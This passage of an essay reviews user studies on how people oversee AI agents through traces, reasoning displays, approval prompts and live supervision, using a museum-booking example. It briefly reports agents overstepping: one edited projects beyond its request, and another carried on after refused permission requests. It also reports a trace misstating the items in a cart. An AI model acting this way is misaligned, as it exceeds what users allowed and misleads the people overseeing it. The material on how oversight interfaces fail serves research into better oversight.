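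A weakness at any point limits the whole chain because the probabilities multiply. If each condition holds 90% of the time once the earlier ones hold, the user corrects about 59% of the mistakes. If she judges only 40% of them correctly and the other figures stay at 90%, she corrects 26%. Showing her all the faulty steps instead of 90% of them would raise that only to 29%.

### Looking and checking

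*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they sometimes or often reviewed the models' written reasoning. The researchers chose these people for their familiarity with such models, so most users probably read it less often.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results, but they wanted their oversight to be efficient, not perfect. One shortcut was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which saves a lot of reading but can miss errors that nobody thought to test for.

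In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they did. Some of those who missed a defect had run generic checks that couldn't reveal it, and others had evidence of it but misread it, so a log of their clicks would have made many of them look careful.

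### Three studies of one agent's trace

The most detailed work on agents' traces uses Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The first appears to use the same sessions as the Magentic-UI trial described earlier. Participants could check the agent's work against a trace that listed its plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

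Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the trace, which listed three items as added to the cart, although the browser showed only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer.

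These counts overstate how often people missed a mistake, because participants accepted some mistakes they had noticed. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, and many focused on the final answer.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. A *citation* summary justified the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A *specification* listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked those the agent had met according to its trace, and listed the assumptions it had made. Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct. With each kind of summary, they judged three answers, two of which were wrong. They could always open the full trace.

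| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best summary from the worst. Each summary came with its own tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the gap. The specification took over two minutes longer than the other summaries, and participants using it went back to the full trace more often because they had lost track of what the agent had done.

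Twelve new participants then compared the original trace with a redesign built around the specification. The redesign marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant used both displays and judged four finished tasks with each. Half of the tasks had been completed incorrectly. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web freely.

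Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the redesign, down from 271 with the original trace. Accuracy hardly changed, at 37 correct judgements out of 48 compared with 35. The published averages imply that the redesign did not help participants catch more errors. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. The redesign also made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with a rating of 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

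### What 12 people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results are spread:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across both conditions, and J is slightly below 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the result. For the time taken to reject a wrong answer, the difference is −41.2 seconds, s is about 61.7 and J is about 0.97, which gives −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

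| Effect of the redesign | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

A confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium decline to a large improvement, so the study can't rule out that the redesign helps. The interval for time includes zero, and the one for confidence barely excludes it. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation appears to treat several judgements by the same person as independent.

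Settling the question of accuracy would require a much larger study. By a standard approximation, an experiment with two separate groups needs about 480 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.18. Having the same people use both displays reduces that number, but rarely to anywhere close to 12. The study is more useful as a warning that a display can speed people up and reassure them without helping them find more mistakes.

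### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But agents usually follow a sensible plan even when they get the answer wrong. Suppose an agent gets half of its tasks right, and its plan looks sensible in 95% of those and 85% of the ones it gets wrong. Seeing a sensible plan then raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only about 53%.

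The museum agent plans to check the calendar, search the email and open the booking page, as the user would have done herself. But she can't tell from the plan whether the agent read her sister's message correctly unless she opens the message. Participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which gave the most prominence to the overall process. That result fits this explanation, although the tasks differed.

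Participants also checked what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched a screenshot, and missed mistakes elsewhere. One pointed out that citations show only sources the agent opened, so readers can't compare them with sources it never opened. Another could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

The process can still be good evidence if the reader checks it against what the task required, which finds more errors than judging whether it looks sensible. One participant caught a wrong answer by noticing that the agent had never read the reviews to see whether the reviewer had a child, which was one of the conditions.

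### Long reasoning traces

Agents can also show the model's written reasoning. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reading it helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates a model's answers to very hard science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

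People who saw only the answers accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, so they were little better than chance at telling them apart. With the full reasoning, they accepted 75% of the right answers but still 54% of the wrong ones. People who saw only an explanation of why the answer was correct accepted 74% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against the answer caught the most errors, accepting 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones.

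In Palod and colleagues' study, full reasoning traces helped people recognise right answers but didn't help them spot wrong ones. People accepted no more wrong answers than before, so the figures for full traces don't quite support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The advantage of arguing both sides is also uncertain, since it amounts to about seven judgements out of 100.

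People judged answers less accurately when they rated the full reasoning as helpful. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 67% judged correctly when they rated the reasoning as unhelpful. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a similar finding that highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

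People seem to do much better with short reasoning traces than with long ones. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people reading the raw reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model reported more mental effort and frustration than people reading other kinds of trace, including summaries of the same reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people traces that averaged fewer than four steps, in six formats, some with a single planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located the error 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7.7% of sound traces. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, they located only 57.1% of errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of sound traces, though slightly more people preferred the version with the plan.

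People are less likely to notice a missing step in an explanation than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was acceptable. Each person read one explanation and reported whether it contained an error. They flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those that skipped an important step. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound ones. Confident wording made errors harder to notice. People flagged 40.5% of confidently worded explanations and 50.4% of hedged ones.

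People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some of the skipped steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. Making moral judgements is also very different from booking tickets. But the museum agent's worst mistake is also an omission, because it never asked the sister. Nothing in the trace looks wrong, so the user has to notice that a step is missing.

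### Showing what the steps add up to

Some mistakes don't show up in any single step. Suppose the user tells the agent not to pass on anything her sister wrote. Early in the task, the agent copies a few lines from the sister's email into its notes on the visit, and later it asks to send those notes to the uncle. The uncle is on the guest list and the notes file has a harmless name, so the request looks fine unless the user knows how the agent made the file.

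*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of presenting approval requests. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per interface, each approved or refused 12 requests, making 960 decisions in all. Half of the requests broke a limit the user had set, some by themselves and others only in combination with earlier steps.

| What the person saw | Forbidden requests approved | Permitted requests approved | Median time |
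|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's limits and a full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

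Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which is the strongest result in favour of disclosure in any of these experiments. But the two simpler interfaces left out the limits the user had set as well as the history. A real user would remember at least some of her own instructions, so seeing the history alone would probably help her less than the table suggests.

The log and the final interface contained the same facts, so comparing them tests whether it helps to put those facts together for the person. The final interface quoted the user's limit, highlighted the relevant earlier steps and described the overall effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice data and would now go to the auditor. It left the person to decide whether that was allowed. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the final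 interface reduced approvals of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range likely to contain the true effect under their statistical model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Putting the facts together may well help, but the experiment doesn't establish that it does.

The final interface did no better than the log when a violation depended on a connection running through several steps, which is where people most needed help. In these cases, they approved seven of 30 forbidden requests with each display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence is too compressed for such violations and that people may need a diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

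Participants also saw only correct statements of the combined effect, whereas in a real product a monitoring program would have to work out that effect from the record. In a separate test, the researchers' monitor recognised 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. A user who has learned to rely on such statements may be especially likely to approve violations the monitor misses. Outside an experiment, forbidden requests are also much rarer than one in two, so people may get used to approving.

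### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the experiments described so far, people could take minutes to review a finished task or a paused request. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, instead had people follow an agent step by step. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Twenty-two people did half of the tasks themselves and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the rest. When supervising, they watched a recording of the agent's actions beside its written plan, and could pause it, let it continue or skip the task.

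Supervised tasks went better than unaided ones for ten of the 16 designs and worse for two. For the other four, the manipulation was avoided every time under both arrangements, and the paper counts these ties as successes for oversight. The share of people who avoided the pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%.

But this compares a person alone with a person plus an agent, and the agent deserves some of the credit. When the researchers ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the designs by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those same five had the lowest success rates when people supervised:

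| Manipulative design | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 25% |
| Disguised information | 33% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 50% |
| A harmful default setting | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question | 82% |

Only about 11 people supervised each design, so the individual percentages are rough, but they suggest that people did worst where the agent most needed their help.

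Eight participants described switching back and forth between the plan and the live view, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. Thirteen had to guess the agent's reasons, for example that it had chosen a product because it was the cheapest. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. One accepted its choice of bin bags and realised only on returning to the website that they might be too small. Participants were also slightly more likely to report noticing no manipulation when they supervised the agent (66%) than when they did the task themselves (59%).

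A recording is a limited test of supervision, since participants couldn't take over the browser to correct a mistake. But Norman's crews missed the moving control wheel in much the same way. Watching an agent directs people's attention to what it is doing, so they can miss the small print, which is usually elsewhere on the page.

### Where the chain breaks most often

In these experiments, people failed most often at judging the steps they were shown. With the relevant steps in front of them, they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in the Magentic-UI study, 54% of wrong answers when shown the full reasoning in the study by Palod and colleagues, and 32.5% of forbidden requests when given a complete log. Some of these people may not have understood what they were reading, but this is hard to tell apart from poor judgement because few of the studies measured understanding directly.

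Judgement may not be the main problem in everyday use. The researchers showed people a trace and asked for a verdict, sometimes with a bonus for getting it right. An ordinary user gets no such instruction or bonus, and may well be doing something else while the agent works. If she opens the trace one time in ten, how well she judges it makes little difference. The surveys and interviews mostly cover enthusiasts and professionals, so they can't establish how often people in general look.

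Researchers have done the least testing on whether people act in time, since most of these participants judged finished work. This question deserves more attention because people can notice a mistake without correcting it. In the aquarium task, all three people who noticed the estimated price still ended up with a wrong total.

### The case for showing the steps anyway

These studies tested particular displays, so their results may partly reflect poor display design. Lim and colleagues' results varied widely between formats. The final study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared one trace with another, so it can't show that people would do just as well with no trace. Some tests are also too easy to reveal a benefit. In *ReTrace* (2025), visual overviews helped people see how a model's reasoning was organised, including where it checked its own work. But participants had already judged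 17 of 18 answers correctly from the raw text, which left almost no room for improvement.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing results alone, and the findings for participants who saw only answers to the science questions support this. A confirmation page for four museum tickets looks the same whether or not the agent asked the sister.

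The reply that a better display might help people catch more errors is weaker when a developer uses it to defend an existing product, because it isn't evidence that the current display helps. A company that presents its trace as a safeguard should be able to show how many mistakes people catch with it.

A record is also useful when nobody reads it while the work is happening. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) uses records from three experiments, in which a person worked with a team of agents, to establish who introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Between 59% and 68% of the corrections involved more than one participant. The person caught another participant's error in 18%, 8% and 18% of corrections in the three experiments. The person often did so by seeing that a result made no physical sense, while agents tended to find problems in code and logs.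 A team could use this to decide who should check what, although such a record leaves out the errors that nobody caught.

Programs can read records too. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block suspicious actions without a person having to read anything. With blocking, one agent carried out a forbidden action in six of 120 test runs, down from 52, and completed 100 harmless tasks, down from 104.

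### What a display needs

A display that is meant to help people catch errors should start from what the user asked for, because she needs something to compare the agent's work with. Before the museum agent pays, it might show her three lines:

- **You asked:** "Don't buy tickets until my sister confirms the date."
- **Your sister's reply:** none found.
- **If you approve:** the agent will buy four non-refundable tickets for the Saturday she said she was away.

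The second line makes an omission visible, but only if the program looks for the reply in the mailbox. In the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the trace reported that the agent had met it, even if the report was false. They suspect that the green ticks contributed to people's misplaced confidence. A display should therefore distinguish between "confirmed", "contradicted" and "not found", and link each entry to evidence the user can open. It should do the same for the agent's assumptions, which participants valued highly.

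The third line combines several steps into one effect, and the payment can't go through until she has read it. For longer chains of steps, she may need to see how each one led to the next. Everything else can stay in the full trace, which she can open with one click if something looks odd.

Where possible, the program should also run checks that fail visibly. People caught visible failures far more readily than silent ones, so a calendar conflict shown in red will probably help the user more than another page of reasoning. But the checks have to test what the user cares about, or a pass will falsely reassure her.

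Nobody has yet tested all of this together. A developer who tries it should plant realistic mistakes, including omissions, and count how many of them people catch and correct. Asking users which display they prefer, or how confident they feel, would be easier, but in several of these studies the answers were misleading about how well people caught errors.

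## What users must understand about an agent's work

The three-line display for the museum payment is short because a user needs to know far less than a full trace contains. What she needs depends on what she is about to do. Before delegating, she has to judge whether the task is safe to hand over. When she comes back, she has to decide whether to accept the work, correct it or take over. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, list the questions a user needs answered: what the agent can do, what it is doing and about to do, whether it had side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. For handovers, it helps to sort this knowledge into four kinds:

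- *What the agent can reach.* The museum agent can read all of the user's email, including messages that have nothing to do with the visit, and can spend up to the card's limit.
- *What it is doing now.* It may be comparing dates, waiting for a password or about to pay.
- *What it has decided on her behalf.* She never mentioned a time or a type of ticket, so the agent had to settle both.
- *How to reverse it.* She can delete a calendar entry whenever she likes, but she can't get her money back for the tickets.

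A user can have one kind of knowledge without the others. If she watches the agent fill in a payment form, she knows what it is doing, but she may have forgotten that it can still read her email. Before she delegates, she most needs to know what the agent can access and which of its actions can be undone, because these limit how much harm a mistake can do. When she returns, she most needs to know what the agent decided, since she can miss an unwanted decision in work that looks finished.

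### Seeing every click

Suppose the user watches the agent click on the right Saturday, select "General admission" and stop at the payment page. The children want to go for the dinosaurs, but the dinosaur gallery needs a separate ticket. Watching the clicks doesn't show her that option, just as it didn't show her the alternative to the 11 o'clock slot.

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. An invented teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets will cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher gives the children's ages, expecting a youth price, and checks the agent's answer against the website. When the class arrives, it owes a surcharge, because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. The agent's price was valid for the request, even though it was wrong for this teacher. A more capable agent could make the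 same mistake, since the request didn't say where the children lived and the teacher didn't know to include it.

The researchers tested whether it helps to show people the alternatives an agent didn't choose. They recruited 48 people with some knowledge of statistics and gave them AI-generated analyses of two questions, including whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Each question had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from negative to positive. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the one with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. Participants gave their own estimate before and after seeing the analyses.

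The main measure was the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (result shown − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and ends at 20 has given that result a weight of 0.5. The weight participants gave to extreme results was about 0.28 lower when they could see alternatives. They also spent over two minutes longer on the display and found the material more demanding. Few thought of alternatives unprompted. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or statistical model that the agent hadn't used.

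The study always used an extreme analysis as the single one, which made showing only one look especially bad. If an agent picked an analysis near the middle, seeing the others would change people's estimates less. The study was also too small to settle whether three alternatives work better than nine. Still, it supports a simple change to the museum booking. The agent could list "general admission" next to "admission with dinosaurs" without buying either, and the user would immediately see that the agent had made a choice.

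### What practitioners see and what they go by

People who use agents every day also learn about them mostly from what they see on the screen. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents such as Claude Code and then surveyed 115 others. Most survey respondents reviewed the agent's changes by hand (73.9%) or checked its logs or reasoning (67.0%), and 39.1% had another tool or agent check the work. They built their understanding from the results, often after the agent had acted.

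Almost half of the interviewees said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all, whereas 73.0% of survey respondents said they understood it fully. Yet 62.6% of respondents also doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 gave both answers. These respondents may have meant only that they understood the output. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Interviewees were much less sure how an agent chose its steps, when it would ask for permission, where their data went and what its subagents were doing.

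With so much out of sight, they relied on cues when an agent asked to do something. The survey put these to the 107 respondents who hadn't ruled out having seen such requests:

| Response to a request | Cue | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | The agent will only read | 98.1% |
| | It works in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Its access has clear bounds | 81.3% |
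| | The tool or its vendor has earned their trust | 57.0% |
| Less likely to allow | The agent will delete files | 69.2% |
| | The action doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Full administrative control of the computer | 56.1% |

Going by these answers, most respondents would not have let the museum agent start, because it needs the user's email. Their cues are sensible for judging how far an action reaches and whether it can be undone, but they help little in spotting the decisions an agent makes. Buying general admission fits the task, stays within the card's limit and involves no sensitive files, so nothing about the request would prompt a user to check it more closely. Reading is also riskier than nearly all respondents' answers imply, since an agent that misreads the sister's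 message can go on to book the wrong day.

Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so what they approve in practice may be different.

The interviews also show that knowing what an agent can access can mislead users. One practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed others too, which was within its access but beyond the request. Another practitioner refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on with a new approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether this approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that an agent's request state whether the action can be undone and how, so that the user doesn't have to guess from the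 type of action.

### Decisions made while the user is away

*What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that users often can't spot an unwanted decision early by watching what the agent looks up. The researchers gave agents a research task and a description of the user, then let the agents work alone. For each task, they wrote pairs of descriptions that differed in one fact. In one task, for example, the user wanted a backpacking itinerary in Southeast Asia and was described as a student from Suzhou, male in one version and female in the other. Language models then judged whether each search and each final recommendation leaned towards one version of the user or the other.

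Agents' searches reflected the difference between two versions of a user much less than their final recommendations did. In the main comparison, which covered 110 pairs and five model families, searches scored 0.15 and final recommendations 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no average difference and 1 means every pair differed in the expected direction. In an earlier exploratory set, agents working for both versions of the user looked into the same broad question in 363 of 390 comparisons. Where the searches showed no difference and the judges could compare the final reports, the recommendations still differed as expected in 27 of 28 pairs. In 84 of the 86 runs that included both searches and a saved draft, the agent saved its first draft only after its last search, so drafts didn't give much warning either.

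The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a search can reveal less of a preference than a report can. The judges could compare the final reports in only 62.7% of pairs. The human checks are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the totals for 312 items are extrapolated from an audit of 13, and the two main reviewers agreed on only eight of those. Still, the study suggests that someone who watches only an agent's searches will learn little about what it will recommend. It doesn't show that agents make bad choices, since the recommendations mostly moved in the direction the user's details implied.

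An interface can make decisions visible while the agent is still working. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of seconds to a few minutes and interviewed 12 people, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent to catch mistakes, but most found the traces illegible and felt they were wasting time. Eleven switched to other work, which tended to hold their attention longer than they intended.

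The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent's window. It reads the agent's work as it happens and lists choices that the user's request left open, such as how a potluck planner calculates the number of dishes a group needs. Sixteen people made short videos or small web tools with and without Sidecar. With it, they spent 13% of their waiting time on other browser tabs, compared with 35% without it, and six discovered unwanted decisions before the agent had finished. One said the panel had shown "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about".

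Participants' median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. They didn't mind thinking harder about their own project, but they also had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing, and new suggestions could arrive while they were still considering the last one. Pu and colleagues relied on surveys, usage logs and interviews, and didn't report whether the finished work was better. Five participants said novelty played a part in their interest.

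The decisions worth showing depend on the user. One designer saw gaps in the algorithm behind her sign-up list but found them irrelevant, because she had deliberately left the algorithm to the agent. She wanted to know where the agent had got the spacing and the font.

An agent that runs for many hours may make far too many decisions to list. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for between a few minutes and more than 19 hours. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 items when the experiment called for 2,000. Another traced a ruined experiment to one faulty condition in the code, and caught it only because the result looked suspicious to an expert. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan, but later found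 an error in how it had done so.

Every interviewee delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive. One reported accepting the agent's top recommendation about 80% of the time when the agent set out the options with reasons. The recommendations may have been good, or the interviewee may have relied on the agent too much, and an interview isn't enough to tell which.

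Atlas, the system the researchers built, draws a run as a tree, with branches for directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen participants, all researchers, each reviewed one long run with Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. Their median rating for the transparency of the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and 13 of them reported a lower workload with Atlas. The chat log also contained the rejected directions, but participants struggled to find them.

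The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run. Earlier experiments on traces found that a clearer display can raise people's confidence without helping them catch more errors. Some participants found the two interfaces equally useful for judging whether the findings answered their question. A tree of major directions might leave out a sample limit of 20 if the agent never treated it as a decision worth mentioning.

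### Whether delegating erodes understanding

Even a good account of the agent's decisions may not prepare someone to take over, because people who delegate a task may not learn what they would have learned by doing it. This worry is more specific than the general out-of-the-loop problem, and programming experiments can test it by asking people about code they have just produced.

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program by hand and another with help from a language model in a chat window. The researchers then planted errors in both programs, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked the participants to find them without running the code.

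| Program | Planted errors found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the model's help | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The unseen program contained five errors and the others four, so the time people spent on it isn't exactly comparable. But people clearly understood code they had produced with the model better than a stranger's code, and somewhat worse than code they had written themselves. They said they had spotted 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34.3% in the model-assisted code.

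With the model's help, participants wrote the program about ten minutes faster, but they took 30 seconds longer to check it and missed about one more error in every three programs. The time saved outweighs this loss if the errors are minor, but not if a single missed error wastes a day. One participant, who had submitted the code as soon as it passed the tests, called the rest "a problem for my future self". Each task involved writing only one function, and several participants expected the gap to grow with larger programs.

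An agent that edits files directly leaves the user less to do than a chatbot does. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 54 computer science students who built a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to add features without the agent, those who had used it started from better code but were less able to build on it. They did only slightly better than the others, and did worse after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version.

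Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully showed better understanding, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. Those who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let edits through automatically. These two groups had seven and six students, and the careful reviewers already knew more about web development.

Not all of the questions tested knowledge that a takeover requires. Some asked which functions existed in the code, which a student can look up. Others asked what would happen if a piece of code changed, which is much closer to what a repair involves. This was the only type of question on which the agent's users didn't clearly do worse, but each student answered at most three of these, so the study could easily have missed a difference. The study is stronger evidence that delegation weakens people's memory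 of the code than that it leaves them unable to predict how the code behaves.

Results from other experiments differ. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI help scored 89% on a programming assessment, and students without it scored 69%. But only 48% of those with AI help could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 85% of those without. Qiao, Shihab and Haque (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found that GitHub's Copilot helped students change an existing program but neither improved nor noticeably harmed their understanding of it. After writing code, students who understood more went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as those who understood less. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people answered questions about pieces of code about equally well with and without AI help, averaging 3.22 and 3.23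 out of 4, although slower reactions suggested that the help made them work harder.

A likely explanation is that the last two experiments used code the participants hadn't written, so AI help couldn't take away the understanding that comes from writing it. Scores in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* were also so high that a difference would have been hard to detect.

Losing a skill is different from forgetting one piece of work. Oertel and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored lower on a later quiz, especially if they had left writing the code to the AI. This shows that they learned less of a new skill, but none of these experiments tested whether experienced programmers lose a skill they already have, as Bainbridge feared plant operators would.

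The loss may also be smaller than in these experiments for someone who expects to take over. Oertel's team and Balepur's both kept the later test secret so that participants wouldn't study for it. In earlier memory research that Oertel and colleagues cite, people who stored information outside their heads did worse on a surprise test, but the loss almost disappeared when they knew the test was coming and had to store the information anyway. An agent could therefore help by telling the user at the start which parts of a task she might have to take over.

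### Using tools without understanding them

Many people would say they don't need to understand any of this, just as they drive without knowing how a gearbox works. Maes was content to leave her car to a mechanic. A third of the people Oertel's team interviewed were happier to leave code to a model when the task was simple, unimportant or easy to check. One student in Balepur's study asked what the point of learning it all was when the AI could build it. Balepur and colleagues accept that getting the work done may be enough for a personal project made for fun.

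The argument is a good one, but it applies only to the workings of a tool. The museum user doesn't need to know how the booking page stores her choices or how the model turns a screenshot into a click. Some decisions also count as workings, such as the designer's choice of algorithm. If any competent choice would suit the user equally well, she loses nothing by not knowing which one was made.

Users can have all four kinds of knowledge without understanding how the agent works. A car owner who has never opened the bonnet still knows who has the keys, where the car is and whether the garage has agreed to take it back if the repair fails. She also expects the mechanic to ring before replacing the engine. A user buying museum tickets needs to know that the agent can read her email, that it is about to pay, that it chose tickets that exclude the dinosaurs and that the museum won't refund them.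 If she trusts the agent to finish alone, knowing that it is about to pay is no longer important. The other three facts matter even when the agent makes no technical mistakes, because their importance depends on what she wants and what losses she can accept.

The comparison with a car also works only if somebody else can do the repair. A museum user who takes over can complete the booking form with skills she already has, so she mostly needs to catch up on the decisions. A programmer who takes over a failing program that no agent can fix has to know how it works. If she saved time earlier by not learning this, she may have to spend that time now.

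## Permission and informed consent

A permission prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one of an agent's actions. The agent can continue as soon as the person taps "approve", even if they misunderstood what they were approving. They have then given permission without informed consent, like a car owner who agrees to an engine replacement because she thinks the mechanic is asking about an oil change.

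Medical ethics has worked on this problem for much longer than software design. Beauchamp and Faden (1995), in *Informed Consent*, break consent into seven elements, four of which matter most for agents:

- *Disclosure*: somebody tells the person the material facts, meaning those a reasonable person would need in order to choose between the options.
- *Understanding*: she grasps those facts.
- *Voluntariness*: she decides without others controlling her.
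- *Authorisation*: she intentionally gives someone the authority to act.

The remaining elements are competence, a recommendation and a decision in favour of a plan.

"Informed consent" also has two senses, which *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) calls autonomous authorisation and effective consent. A person gives autonomous authorisation when she intentionally authorises something, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. She gives effective consent when her approval satisfies an institution's rules. A mature 15-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation even though the hospital's rules don't accept her consent, and an adult who signs a form without reading it may give effective consent without autonomously authorising anything.

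Doctors have often confused consent with disclosure. In a 1982 survey that Beauchamp and Faden cite, only 26% of American doctors said informed consent involved the patient giving permission, and most thought of it as explaining the treatment. Permission prompts tend to have the opposite fault, because they always collect an answer but may explain very little.

### "The user clicked approve, so the user consented"

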